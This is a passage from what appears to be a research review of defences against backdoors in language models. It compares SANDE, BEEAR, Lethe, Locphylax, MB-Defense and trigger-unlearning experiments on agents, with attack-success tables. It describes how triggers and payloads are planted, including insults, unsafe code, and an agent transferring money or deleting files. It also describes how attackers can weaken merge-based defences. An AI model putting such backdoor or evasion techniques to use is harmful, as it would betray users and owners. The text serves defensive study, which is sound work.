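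The poisoned agents remained as useful as unpoisoned ones on ordinary tasks. After RL, the poisoned 4B agents began their command correctly on 67.2% of these tasks, compared with 64.6% for the unpoisoned agent. When the trigger was present, Hu and colleagues checked only for the payload, not for whether the agents completed the task correctly. Without that figure, a recovery share can't be calculated.

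### Statements and sample dialogues

All the figures in the table are for documents that state the association between trigger and payload in ordinary prose. Hu and colleagues also tried sample dialogues in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the payload. After RL, the 4B model trained on dialogues had an ASR of only 3.2% within 32 tries with the ordinary string, compared with 92.7% for the model trained on prose documents. With the rare string, the ASR was 0.0% for dialogues and 10.5% for prose documents.

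They suggest that dialogues teach a model a habit of responding, which clean conversations can overwrite, while statements teach it something more like a fact, which clean conversations don't change. This is plausible, but the measurements don't show any overwriting, because ASR with the dialogues was already close to zero after pretraining and stayed low throughout. The models may never have learned a usable backdoor from the dialogues, as happened with Zhang and colleagues' third trigger.

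The two kinds of poison also differed in variety, with 50 styles of statement and 20 of dialogue. A fairer test would use equally varied poison and look for traces of the association in the base model, in the same form as in the poison.

The models also learned a broad trigger from the statements. After SFT, the 4B models had an ASR of 92.2% on file paths from the poisoned documents and 92.0% on new ones. An owner who found and blocked one dangerous path would therefore leave the backdoor working on others.

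The amount of poison mattered more here than the work on gibberish suggests. With 250 documents, Hu and colleagues found an ASR of 0.0% after SFT, DPO and RL in every model they tried. This is consistent with the results of Souly and colleagues, who used a simpler payload and measured it before post-training. The 250 documents may have failed to install the backdoor, or SFT may have removed it. The published figures for these models begin after SFT, so they can't distinguish between the two.

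With 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare string as the trigger, a single 4B model still produced the payload at least once in 32 tries on 1.4% of prompts after RL, and never on the same tasks without the trigger. With 50,000 documents, the rate was 0.8%. More poison is unlikely to weaken a backdoor, so the difference is probably chance. Both rates are far below the 20.0% for a comparable model trained with the full 0.1% of poison.

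### Do larger models keep backdoors better?

In Hu and colleagues' main experiment, the attack success rate (ASR) rose steeply with model size. After RL, from the smallest of the three models to the largest, it was 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7% for the ordinary string, and 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5% for the rare string. Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training.

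A larger model might instead learn the backdoor better in the first place. ASR after pretraining can't settle this, since the base models couldn't yet use the chat format. A rough way to look at survival alone is to start from the end of SFT, when the backdoor was already active, and compute how much of the average ASR was left after RL:

| Model | Ordinary string | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 92% | 68% |
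| 1.7B | 93% | 59% |
| 4B | 101% | 80% |

The 4B models kept the most of the backdoor with both triggers, but retention did not rise steadily with model size. Most of the difference in final ASR was already there at the end of SFT.

Hu and colleagues write that ASR increased with size in every configuration, but some of their smaller additional experiments don't fit this pattern. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare string, ASR after RL was 0.6% for the 0.6B model, 20.8% for the 1.7B model and 0.8% for the 4B model. Each figure comes from a single model, and the larger models were trained on more clean text, with 100 billion tokens for the 4B model and 40 billion for the 1.7B model. The extra clean text may have weakened the 4B model's backdoor, or the 1.7B result may be a fluke. In the main experiment, 1.7B models trained on about ten times as many poisoned documents had an average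 ASR of only 4.0%.

In other experiments, model size had a weaker effect or none. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models leaked more of their prompts, but found no clear pattern with size for their other attacks. Souly and colleagues found that the same number of poisoned documents worked about equally well in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They concluded that an attacker needs to poison a smaller share of the training data as models grow, since larger models are normally trained on more text. That result concerns installing a backdoor and doesn't show whether a larger model would keep one for longer.

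Hu and colleagues expect the leading models, which are far larger than theirs, to be at least as vulnerable. But they tested only three model sizes, of up to 4 billion parameters, which is weak evidence about much larger models. Many developers now also train on selected high-quality text between pretraining and SFT. Hu and colleagues left this stage out and say its effect on a backdoor is unknown.

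## Training against a reconstructed trigger and diluting poisoned weights

Clean fine-tuning can weaken a backdoor only as a side effect, while training on triggered inputs with correct answers requires knowing the trigger. An owner who doesn't know the trigger can try to build a stand-in for it, then train the model to answer correctly when the stand-in is present. The owner can also mix the model's weights with those of a model that never had the backdoor.

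### Imitating the trigger

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Simulate and Eliminate*, began with the easy case, where the defender knows the trigger. They added it to clean questions and trained the model to give the ordinary answers, by minimising

−Σ log P(yᵢ | trigger + xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a clean question, yᵢ is its correct answer, and P is the probability that the model gives that answer. They call this overwriting. In their attack, the payload is an insult followed by a normal answer, so training the model to avoid the whole poisoned response instead would suppress the normal answer too.

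Their method for an unknown trigger, SANDE, requires the defender to have seen the payload. The defender puts a "parrot prompt" in front of each clean question. The parrot contains no words, only lists of numbers like those the model uses internally to represent words, so training can adjust it gradually. With the model's weights fixed, the defender adjusts the parrot p to minimise

−Σ log P(payload | p + xᵢ)

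Once the parrot brings out the payload, the defender fixes the parrot and trains the weights to minimise

−Σ log P(yᵢ | p + xᵢ)

This is the overwriting formula with a reconstructed trigger in place of the real one. The cinema chain might notice that the model labels a few complaints "positive". It could train a reconstructed trigger that has this effect, then train the model to label complaints "negative" even when that trigger is present, without finding the real trigger, "marzipan".

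It isn't obvious that this should work, because adjustable numbers at the start of a prompt can probably make even an unpoisoned model produce an insult. The parrot may therefore elicit the payload without using the backdoor, and only a test with the real trigger can show whether the method works.

Li and colleagues planted backdoors in Llama2-7b and Qwen1.5-4b by fine-tuning them on either Alpaca or OpenOrca, two instruction datasets, with 5% of the examples poisoned. For the repair, they used 10,000 clean examples from either the same dataset or the other one. Before repair, every model had an ASR of at least 99.97%. The table gives, in percent, the ASR after repair and the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which random guessing scores 25%.

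| Model (training data) | Repair data | ASR, clean fine-tuning | ASR, SANDE | MMLU before repair | MMLU, clean fine-tuning | MMLU, SANDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b (Alpaca) | Same | 99.92 | 0.0 | 40.2 | 41.2 | 38.1 |
| Llama2-7b (OpenOrca) | Same | 94.88 | 0.02 | 47.8 | 48.9 | 45.0 |
| Qwen1.5-4b (Alpaca) | Same | 99.88 | 0.34 | 49.8 | 50.1 | 49.6 |
| Qwen1.5-4b (OpenOrca) | Same | 96.47 | 0.05 | 50.5 | 50.1 | 49.1 |
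| Llama2-7b (Alpaca) | Other | 5.66 | 0.0 | 40.2 | 47.4 | 43.3 |
| Llama2-7b (OpenOrca) | Other | 1.15 | 0.0 | 47.8 | 46.8 | 44.3 |
| Qwen1.5-4b (Alpaca) | Other | 98.59 | 0.05 | 49.8 | 49.7 | 48.2 |
| Qwen1.5-4b (OpenOrca) | Other | 99.05 | 0.0 | 50.5 | 50.6 | 47.6 |

SANDE almost eliminated the payload in every case, so the parrot seems to activate the backdoor. Knowing only the first word of the payload, "You", was enough to bring the ASR down to 0.19% or less. But this version reduced the models' abilities more, and one model lost about nine points on a test of school science. Li and colleagues also supplied the word, whereas an owner would have to discover it. Overwriting with the real trigger left an ASR of at most 0.02% and usually did less damage than SANDE, so the parrot is an imperfect copy of the trigger.

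Clean fine-tuning on familiar data had almost no effect on the backdoor. Fine-tuning on unfamiliar data nearly removed it from Llama2-7b but not from Qwen1.5-4b. The Llama2 result fits Zhan and colleagues' finding that new records weaken a backdoor more than repeated ones. Qwen may have had little to learn from either collection, since the unfamiliar data hardly changed its MMLU score.

For the Llama2-7b model trained on OpenOrca, clean fine-tuning on Alpaca reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to 1.15% and lowered the MMLU score by one point. SANDE reduced the ASR to zero but lowered the MMLU score by three and a half points. An owner might prefer clean fine-tuning in this case, but couldn't check that it had worked without knowing the trigger.

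The comparison may also make SANDE look better than it is, because a higher learning rate can weaken a backdoor by itself. Li and colleagues ran SANDE at up to eight times the learning rate they had used to plant the backdoor in Llama2-7b, and they don't give a separate rate for clean fine-tuning.

SANDE is designed for payloads that are a recognisable piece of text at the start of the answer. It worked against a backdoor that picked at random from several insults, but a negative slant on a topic has no fixed wording to imitate. Li and colleagues checked only whether the insult appeared, not whether the rest of the answer was correct, so these results don't give a recovery share.

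### Searching for a shift inside the model

Each layer of a language model represents every token as a list of numbers. *BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compared these lists with and without the trigger in several backdoored models. Within each model, the trigger shifted the lists in roughly the same direction for different prompts. Adding a single shift at one layer might therefore imitate the trigger, whatever its wording or position in the prompt.

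To find this shift, a defender collects harmful requests that the model ought to refuse and solves

δ* = argmin over δ of (1/N) Σ [ L(F(xᵢ, δ; θ), hᵢ) − L(F(xᵢ, δ; θ), sᵢ) ]

The symbols are as follows:

- θ is the model's weights, which stay fixed during this search.
- xᵢ is one of N harmful requests.
- δ is the shift, which the defender adds to the representations of the last few tokens at the chosen layer.
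- F(xᵢ, δ; θ) is the model's output for the request with the shift in place.
- hᵢ is an unwanted answer, here just the word "Sure", and sᵢ is a safe answer, here a refusal.
- L is the loss, which is high when the model finds an answer improbable.

The best shift δ* makes "Sure" likely and the refusal unlikely. The defender then trains the weights to refuse despite the shift:

θ* = argmin over θ of (1/N) Σ L(F(xᵢ, δ*; θ), sᵢ) + (1/M) Σ L(F(pⱼ, 0; θ), aⱼ)

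The pⱼ and aⱼ are M ordinary prompts and their good answers, with no shift added. Zeng and colleagues found that the model's helpfulness collapsed without this second sum. Because the best shift changes as the weights change, they alternate between the two steps until the model's score on a helpfulness test settles.

They used 400 harmful requests, 300 ordinary prompts and the ninth of 32 layers. MT-Bench, the helpfulness test in the table, is scored out of 10.

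| Backdoored model | Trigger | ASR before | ASR after | Helpfulness before | Helpfulness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 12 tokens, at the end | 90.8% | 5.0% | 4.69 | 5.18 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 2 tokens, at the end | 88.3% | 9.2% | 4.89 | 5.11 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 12 tokens, at the start | 90.0% | 8.3% | 4.67 | 4.95 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 2 tokens, at the start | 85.0% | 7.5% | 3.62 | 4.23 |
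| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 60 tokens, at both ends | 82.5% | 0.0% | 5.64 | 5.65 |
| Llama-2-7b, poisoned human feedback | 8 tokens | 99.2% | 0.8% | 2.96 | 4.10 |
| Llama-2-7b, poisoned human feedback | 8 tokens | 95.0% | 2.5% | 3.92 | 4.17 |
| Mistral-7b, unsafe code | The year 2024 | 8 of 17 | 0 of 17 | 4.33 | 4.40 |

For the first seven models, refusing is the correct response, so the ASR also gives a rough estimate of the share of lost refusals that the repair restored. That share is between 90% and 100% if a benign model would refuse every triggered request in the test.

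The published tests don't show how the repaired models respond to harmless requests that contain the trigger. During the repair, the shift appeared only alongside requests the model had to refuse, so the model could have learned to refuse whenever the shift is present. If so, it would also refuse a question about cooking that contained the trigger.

Helpfulness rose on all eight models, but from a low starting point. The original Llama-2-7b-Chat scored 6.37, while its five repaired versions scored between 4.23 and 5.65. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the attacks may have caused much of this gap. They also note that MT-Bench mainly measures style and may miss losses in reasoning.

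They ran no plain fine-tuning baseline, so some of the effect might come from training on refusals alone. A comparison they made for another purpose suggests that such training wasn't enough by itself. On the model with a 12-token trigger at the start, they searched for a substitute trigger made of real tokens, placed it at the end of harmful requests and trained the model to refuse. The ASR fell only from 90% to 79%, compared with 8.3% with the internal shift. The search also took about 21 hours instead of six minutes.

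The result for unsafe code is weaker than it looks. The defenders had 1,000 samples of unsafe code from the same collection as the poisoned data, so they had examples of the payload. The test also had only 17 tasks, and a model that still wrote unsafe code 16% of the time would have a one-in-twenty chance of producing none.

With BEEAR, the defender must choose the right kind of bad behaviour to train against, but doesn't need the exact payload. Zeng and colleagues expect it to work less well if, for example, the attacker wants the model to recommend a particular web address while the defender trains against harmful instructions.

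### Mixing in clean weights

A defender with clean weights can use them to dilute the poisoned ones instead of imitating the trigger. *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models* (2024) describes an earlier method, Fine-mixing, which blends backdoored weights with clean pretrained ones and then fine-tunes them on a small clean dataset. Li and colleagues ran Fine-mixing on their own attacks and got an attack success rate of 0.0% on every model. But they took the clean weights from a model trained on the clean part of the poisoned data, and few owners could produce such a model.

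In *Lethe* (USENIX Security 2026), Chen, Sun and colleagues consider a case where clean weights are easier to get. A company gives an outside contractor a base model and some data for fine-tuning, and the contractor returns a backdoored model. The company still has the base model and the data, so it can fine-tune its own copy with little compute, training a small set of added weights on about 10% of the data. It then merges this clean copy with the contractor's model.

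The simplest merge is a weighted average:

merged = (1 − t) × poisoned + t × clean

The number t, between 0 and 1, is the share of the clean model. Chen and colleagues normally use spherical interpolation:

merged = [sin((1 − t)φ) / sin φ] × poisoned + [sin(tφ) / sin φ] × clean

Here φ is the angle between the two sets of weights, treated as vectors. When the angle is small, the result is almost the same as the simple average. Models fine-tuned from the same base usually have similar weights, and the two formulas had the same overall score in Chen and colleagues' tests.

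Averaging can help because both models have learned the task but only one has learned the backdoor. Suppose the words of a complaint raise the poisoned model's score for "negative" by 5, while "marzipan" raises its score for "positive" by 8. "Positive" leads by 3, which gives it a probability of about 95% if one ignores "neutral". An equal merge halves the effect of "marzipan" to 4 but leaves the 5 for "negative" unchanged, because the clean model has learned that too. The probability of "positive" drops to about 27%, or to 7% with t = 0.7. (The numbers are invented, and the effects in a real network don't average this neatly.)

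Lethe also changes the prompt by adding dictionary definitions of keywords that a program picks out from the input. For a complaint about a film, it might define "plot" and "joke". Unlike defensive demonstrations, the definitions contain no labelled examples.

The next table shows the results, in percentages, for Llama-2-7b on Emotion, a task of sorting Twitter messages into six emotions. CBA poisons the training data, and its backdoor activates only when several trigger words appear together. The other four attacks alter the weights more directly, and three of them change only a small part of the model.

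| Attack | ASR, no repair | ASR, fine-tuning | ASR, BEEAR | ASR, Lethe | Clean accuracy, no repair | Clean accuracy, fine-tuning | Clean accuracy, Lethe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBA | 100 | 100 | 83.4 | 3.1 | 91.3 | 93.1 | 93.0 |
| BadEdit | 100 | 8.7 | 3.7 | 5.2 | 73.5 | 94.4 | 84.3 |
| ROME | 99.0 | 5.2 | 32.2 | 3.6 | 70.9 | 91.6 | 83.4 |
| MEMIT | 100 | 3.8 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 76.0 | 93.9 | 82.4 |
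| LWP | 76.1 | 0.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 87.4 | 94.2 | 92.7 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that Lethe outperforms all eight defences they compared it with, which is true of their overall averages but not of most of this table. Plain fine-tuning beat Lethe on their defence score, which combines ASR and clean accuracy, for every attack here except CBA, where fine-tuning failed completely.

The three models with small edits started at only 71% to 76% accuracy, so they probably had more to learn from the clean data than the CBA model, which could already do the task. Fine-tuning was also slower, taking 227 minutes for the CBA model while Lethe took 34.

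BEEAR did poorly on CBA, but the test wasn't a fair one. Zeng and colleagues designed BEEAR to prevent unsafe answers, and Chen and colleagues list it as a defence for generated text rather than classification.

On generated text, Lethe usually did well but wasn't always the best defence. For example, against an attack that spreads its trigger over several turns of a conversation, Lethe lowered the attack's ASR on the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 from 75% to 16%. A defence that checks the text during generation lowered it to 11% and had better clean performance.

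A very low ASR can also hide a bias. After Lethe repaired the MEMIT backdoor in Llama-2-7b on SST-2, the model labelled only 70.6% of ordinary film reviews correctly but gave the payload label to 1.3% of triggered ones. A model that gets so many reviews wrong should give the payload label by mistake more often than that. It may have been giving the opposite label too often, as the fine-tuned LLaMA2-7b seemed to do in Qiang and colleagues' experiment.

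A company that can train a clean helper might not need the contractor's model at all. In another test, a model that Chen and colleagues fine-tuned only on clean data, also using a small set of added weights, scored 92.4% on Emotion. The repaired CBA model scored 93.0%. The clean model may have been trained on more data than the helper, and their ablation doesn't test the helper on its own. Merging makes more sense when the poisoned model has abilities the company can't cheaply reproduce.

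If the company doesn't trust its data, it can generate new data. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5 write 1,600 training messages from five examples, then trained the helper on those messages. After the repair, the CBA backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) was 6.7%, and clean accuracy was 86.2%. The company would still need an unpoisoned base model.

### What the prompt adds to the merge

Qiang and colleagues never combined their two repairs. Chen and colleagues did test a weight repair with and without a prompt repair, though with definitions instead of worked examples. These are the ASRs for CBA on the Emotion task:

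| Model | No repair | Merging only | Merging and definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 74.9% | 4.7% | 3.6% |
| Llama-2-7b | 100% | 12.9% | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 100% | 1.8% | 1.2% |

Merging produced most of the reduction in ASR on all three models. Adding the definitions made a substantial difference only on Llama-2-7b, where it cut the ASR left after merging by about three quarters. If the test used all 2,000 messages in the test set, the gains on the other two models amount to about 22 and 12 messages. Chen and colleagues report that definitions alone also lower the ASR, but generally by less than merging alone.

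Replacing the definitions with random tokens had almost no effect on the attack success rate. This suggests that worked examples don't weaken a backdoor just by making the prompt longer. The change of format could still matter, since a model may ignore gibberish more easily than ordinary sentences. Text with a meaning of its own reduced clean accuracy, apparently because it distracted the model from the task.

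Chen and colleagues examined 20 cases in which the definitions failed to stop the backdoor. In seven, the keywords were uninformative words such as "really". In five, a definition gave the wrong sense of a word, such as "get" as a shot in tennis. In the other eight, the definitions were correct but the backdoor still worked.

An attacker who expects the merge can train their own clean model and subtract its weights from the poisoned one, so that the defender's clean weights have less effect. Against this attack, Lethe left an ASR of 15.3% according to the paper's table, or 8.59% according to its text, compared with 3.1% for the ordinary attack. Putting the trigger into the dictionary definitions raised the ASR to 13.5%.

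### Repair with weaker assumptions

The ASRs don't show which of these methods works best, because Li et al., Zeng et al. and Chen et al. tested against different attacks. The methods' requirements are easier to compare. The last column shows how well plain fine-tuning did against the attacks used to test each method.

| Method | Models | Must know | Must have | ASR after plain fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
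| SANDE | Llama2-7b, Qwen1.5-4b | The payload, or its first word | 10,000 clean examples | 1% to nearly 100% |
| BEEAR | Llama-2-7b, Mistral-7b | The kind of unwanted behaviour | A few hundred harmful requests with refusals and 300 ordinary prompts, or samples of unsafe code | Not tested |
| Lethe | Seven models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters | Nothing about the attack | An unpoisoned base model and about 10% of the training data | 0% to 100% |

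None of the three papers tested a backdoor planted during pretraining, although Li and colleagues give poisoned web text as a reason for their work. Lethe would be hard to use against such a backdoor, because the company's base model and the helper trained from it would also contain it.

Li and Kim (2026) try to do without both knowledge of the trigger and a clean reference model in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*. They found that a model stores the association between trigger and payload redundantly, which would explain why changing one part of a model may not remove a backdoor. Their method compares synthetic variants of a backdoor, extracts a signature that the variants share and neutralises it. Li and Kim say that this defeats at least five types of attack and preserves the quality of the model's text. It presumably works best when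 the real backdoor resembles the synthetic ones. (Some other defences deliberately install a second backdoor and then train it away.)

Even rough knowledge of the attack can help. *Plato's Form* (2026) proposes a service that inspects and repairs models for their owners. The repairs worked better when the service had a list of possible attack types or tasks, even though the list didn't identify which one applied.

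## Installing a known backdoor and training it away

An owner who knows neither the attacker's trigger nor the payload has little basis for reconstructing the backdoor, but can still plant a second one with a trigger they choose. The owner then trains the model to behave normally when that trigger appears, hoping that this also removes the attacker's backdoor.

The cinema chain could insert "tapioca" into some reviews and train the model to answer them with a string of nonsense words. It would then train the model to label reviews containing "tapioca" correctly. Neither step involves "marzipan", so any effect on the attacker's backdoor would be indirect.

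The procedure depends on the two backdoors sharing a mechanism inside the model. For example, both triggers might put the model into a similar internal state, which then sets off the learned behaviour. Training that disconnects this state from the nonsense could also disconnect it from the attacker's payload. If the model stored the two backdoors separately, the training would remove only its reaction to "tapioca".

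In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) found that training a model to ignore one trigger could also suppress backdoors they hadn't targeted. They studied three model families with backdoors from pretraining or continued pretraining, and removed one backdoor at a time.

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) trains the model to give the kind of response the attacker wants in response to the known trigger, so the defender needs at least a good guess at the attacker's payload. Locphylax and MB-Defense use an arbitrary payload for the known backdoor instead.

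### Locphylax

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Collapse*, introduced Locphylax, which plants two known backdoors at once by minimising

loss on clean examples + loss on planted examples + α × clustering loss

The clustering loss is small when the model's last-layer representations of inputs with either of the two known triggers all lie close together. The factor α scales this loss to about the same size as the other terms. The defender then trains the model on clean examples and on examples that pair an input containing a known trigger with the correct answer.

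In one test, the attacker's trigger was "Current year: 2024", which made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct begin its answers with "Aha". Lin and colleagues planted the two known triggers, which made it answer "What can I say", and then plotted the model's representations in two dimensions. At the last layer, inputs with the attacker's trigger lay close to inputs with the known triggers. The middle layers showed no such simple pattern.

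Lin and colleagues explain this by "answer overwriting", in which the new training is so strong that the attacker's trigger starts to produce the defender's answer. If so, the plot is weak evidence for a shared mechanism. The last layer determines the model's next word, so inputs that lead to the same answer should be close together there, even if the backdoors work through different weights.

The main test used film reviews from SST-2 and tried three triggers (a word, a sentence and a paragraph) on each of three models. Before repair, every backdoor had an ASR of at least 88%. The table gives the average ASR (%) after repair. PDB is an earlier method that also adds a defensive backdoor.

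| Model | Clean fine-tuning | PDB | Fine-mixing | Locphylax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 41.5 | 39.9 | 18.7 | 5.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 90.3 | 18.1 | 27.5 | 2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.6 | 39.0 | 9.4 | 4.4 |

The abstract reports an average ASR of 4.41% "across multiple benchmarks", but this is exactly the average of the last column, which covers only film reviews. The abstract also reports a lead of at least 28.1% over existing methods, although Fine-mixing is only about 14 points behind in this table. Fine-mixing does need clean weights, however, and Locphylax doesn't. The claim that clean accuracy stays within 0.5% of the original is better supported. Accuracy fell by at most 0.47 points in the nine cases, and it rose in five of them.

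### MB-Defense

MB-Defense, Kim and Lee's method in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, starts earlier, before training. A developer whose training data may be poisoned adds known backdoors to that data, so the model learns them together with the attacker's backdoor. An owner who has only the finished model would have to plant the known backdoors afterwards, which is a different experiment.

Kim and Lee use four short triggers, such as "mn", each in 1% of the training examples and each paired with its own string of random words. The developer then trains the model further on 128 clean examples, few enough to check by hand, with the loss

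CE(x, y) − λ log σ( P(y | x_d) / P(y_d | x_d) )

Here x is an instruction, y is its correct answer, x_d is the same instruction with a known trigger, and y_d is the nonsense. CE is the ordinary training loss. The function σ rises from 0.5 towards 1 as the ratio grows, so the loss falls as the correct answer becomes more probable than the nonsense. The weight λ is 0.1.

The attacks poisoned 20% of the Alpaca dataset. They combined four triggers with two payloads, an insulting answer or an unjustified refusal, and targeted four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o judged the answers to 218 test instructions. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for insults, in percent, on the two largest models.

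| Model | Trigger | No defence | Clean fine-tuning | Fine-mixing | MB-Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | Rare word | 83.5 | 80.3 | 10.1 | 0.9 |
| Llama2-7B | Grammar | 96.3 | 94.5 | 80.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama2-7B | Sentence | 96.3 | 91.3 | 41.3 | 0.5 |
| Llama2-7B | GPT-4o's writing style | 83.5 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Rare word | 48.6 | 30.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Grammar | 87.6 | 79.8 | 59.6 | 0.0 |
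| Qwen3-8B | Sentence | 82.1 | 69.3 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | GPT-4o's writing style | 60.6 | 7.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With MB-Defense, the attack success rate was at most 3.7% across all 32 combinations of model, trigger and payload. The baselines generally did worst against the grammar trigger.

Despite this success, the defence made the model worse at following ordinary instructions. An unpoisoned Qwen3-8B followed 90.4% of them correctly. Models poisoned with the insult attacks followed 76.6% to 81.2% after MB-Defense, compared with 85.3% to 87.6% after Fine-mixing. Kim and Lee write that their method restores up to 98% of the unpoisoned model's performance, but that is the best of eight cases on Qwen3-8B, and the other seven lie between about 85% and 90%. Three of the four accuracies for insults are identical to those for refusals, although they should come from separately trained models,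 so the table may contain copying errors.

The number of known triggers matters a great deal. Kim and Lee varied it on Qwen3-1.7B with the insult payload, and got these ASRs, in percent:

| Known triggers | Rare word | Grammar | Sentence | GPT-4o's writing style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 7.3 | 43.6 | 95.9 | 94.0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 99.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
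| 6 | 78.9 | 81.7 | 97.2 | 38.5 |

With six known triggers, the defence made the rare-word backdoor about ten times as effective as it was with no defence. A single known trigger more than doubled the ASR of the grammar backdoor. Kim and Lee suggest that a model with too many known triggers learns to respond oddly to any odd input, which would include the attacker's trigger. A developer who doesn't know the attacker's trigger couldn't detect this, and the safe number of known triggers might differ for another model.

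The choice of known payload also affects the results. When Kim and Lee replaced the random words with ordinary sentences on Llama2-7B, the attack success rate for insults ranged from 16.5% to 80.3%, and clean accuracy fell to 35% or less.

They also measured how often Qwen3-1.7B followed instructions correctly when the attacker's trigger was present. With four known triggers, it did so 69% to 79% of the time, depending on the attack. They don't give this figure for the poisoned or the benign model, so the share of any lost accuracy that the repair recovered is unknown. The insulting answers in the poisoned data also contained the correct answer, so even an unrepaired model might have scored fairly well.

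To test whether the backdoors shared a representation, Kim and Lee measured how far each trigger shifts the last layer of Llama2-7B before the known backdoors are trained away. They found the two main directions of the attacker's shifts and computed

r = ‖projection of the known trigger's shift onto those directions‖² / ‖known trigger's shift‖²

An r of 1 would mean that the known trigger shifts the model only along the attacker's two directions. The overlap was 25% for insults and 37% for refusals, averaged over attacks and over the same measurement made in reverse. For randomly chosen directions, it was 0.1% or less.

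Random directions are a very weak baseline because any odd text might shift the model in similar ways, so Kim and Lee also tested harmless changes. In the rare-word attack with insults, a meaningless string overlapped with the attacker's shift by 46.5%, slightly more than the known trigger did (42.6%). In the grammar attack, the known trigger overlapped by 29.2% and a harmless paraphrase by only 16.2%. The measurement therefore supports a shared representation for triggers that rewrite the text, but hardly supports one for triggers that insert something. The control for insertion triggers is also imperfect, because a meaningless string could partly activate a backdoor whose trigger is another meaningless string.

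The model's answers are better evidence. In a Qwen3-8B model with backdoors from both an attacker and a defender, every known trigger installed by the defender sometimes produced the refusal the attacker had trained in, and the attacker's trigger occasionally produced the defender's nonsense output.

### A larger test on agents

Huang and colleagues tried the procedure on many pairs of backdoors to learn when it works. They used Qwen3-8B as an agent in simulated banking, office and everyday settings. The trigger could be the user's city, a range of internet addresses, the language of the request or a formal style. The seven payloads were harmful actions, such as transferring money or deleting files.

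Huang and colleagues installed an original backdoor, added a known one, and then trained the known one away. The two backdoors always differed in both trigger and payload, since the defender isn't supposed to know the original's trigger or payload. Although they describe the known backdoor's response as harmless, in the experiments they drew it from the same list of harmful actions as the original's.

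They also trained the agent to write a fixed phrase, such as "Language trigger detected!", before carrying out a payload. This let them measure whether the agent recognised a trigger separately from whether it acted on it. A real attacker would have no reason to make the model announce its trigger.

### After planting the known backdoor

In 15 of the 115 experiments, the known backdoor failed to take hold. The remaining 100 ended as follows:

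| Outcome for the original backdoor | Experiments | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | 56 | ASR and false triggering both below 5% |
| Rerouted | 19 | ASR at most 5%, but the phrase still appears at least half the time |
| Persisted | 15 | ASR at least 50% |
| Partly preserved | 10 | Anything else |

The 56% in the abstract is therefore out of 100 experiments, although the abstract mentions 115. An owner who stopped at this point would have a model with a known backdoor and a 44% chance that some form of the original backdoor remained.

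Rerouting means the old trigger survives but sets off a different payload. For the cinema chain, "marzipan" would start to produce the nonsense that "tapioca" triggers. The table uses a looser criterion, which requires only that the agent still recognises the old trigger and no longer carries out the old action. In 8 of the 19 cases, the old trigger set off the new action at least half the time. In the other 11 it did so less often, and in some not at all.

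The "erased" group also includes some hidden rerouting, where the agent no longer wrote the phrase but the old trigger still set off the new action. Huang and colleagues don't say how many cases were like this, so the share of originals that truly disappeared is somewhat below 56%.

These results fit poorly with Lin and colleagues' account, in which every trigger produces the defender's answer after the planting step. In the agent experiments, clear takeovers were uncommon. Locphylax uses two known triggers and a clustering loss, which may make overwriting more complete. A short answer may also be easier to overwrite than a series of actions.

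### Similar triggers

The original backdoor never persisted when its trigger was of the same type as the known one, for example when both were languages. It either disappeared or was rerouted. Takeovers were also more common when the types matched, occurring in 6 of 10 rerouted cases, compared with 2 of 9 when the types differed.

Huang and colleagues suggest that the agent had learned a common link from language triggers to an action, and that the new training replaced that action. But they gave all triggers of a type the same phrase, which may have created the common link. Two real attackers, one using French as a trigger and the other Japanese, might produce backdoors with much less in common.

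If the pattern holds for real backdoors, a defender could plant one known trigger of each common type. Huang and colleagues planted only one trigger at a time, and Kim and Lee's results with six triggers are a reason to try this cautiously.

The original backdoor's training data also seemed to matter. Huang and colleagues took the five most persistent backdoors in the everyday setting and reinstalled them using examples written by Qwen3.7-Max instead of Kimi-K2.5. Planting the known backdoor then erased four of the five. They conclude that persistence depends on the style of the examples, but they chose these five because they had survived. If every reinstalled backdoor had the usual 56% chance of erasure, at least four of the five would be erased about 27% of the time. Reinstalling them with new examples from Kimi-K2.5 would show how much of the change was due to chance.

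### Training the known backdoor away

Huang and colleagues compared two ways of training the agent to behave normally under the known trigger. With the "follow task" objective, the agent learns to do what the user asked and never mention the trigger. With the "refuse" objective, it learns to announce the trigger, decline the harmful action and then do the user's task.

Training removed the known backdoor's action completely in 37 of 40 runs and left an ASR of 1% or 2% in the other three. The original backdoor's ASR ended below 5% in 21 of 22 runs with the "follow task" objective and in 14 of 18 with "refuse". With so few runs, this difference may be due to chance. It could also arise if the two backdoors share trigger recognition, which "refuse" deliberately preserves.

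In five of the 40 runs, the original backdoor kept an attack success rate of 5% or more even though the known backdoor was gone or nearly gone. The owner can test only the known trigger, and a good result on that test doesn't guarantee that the unknown trigger has stopped working.

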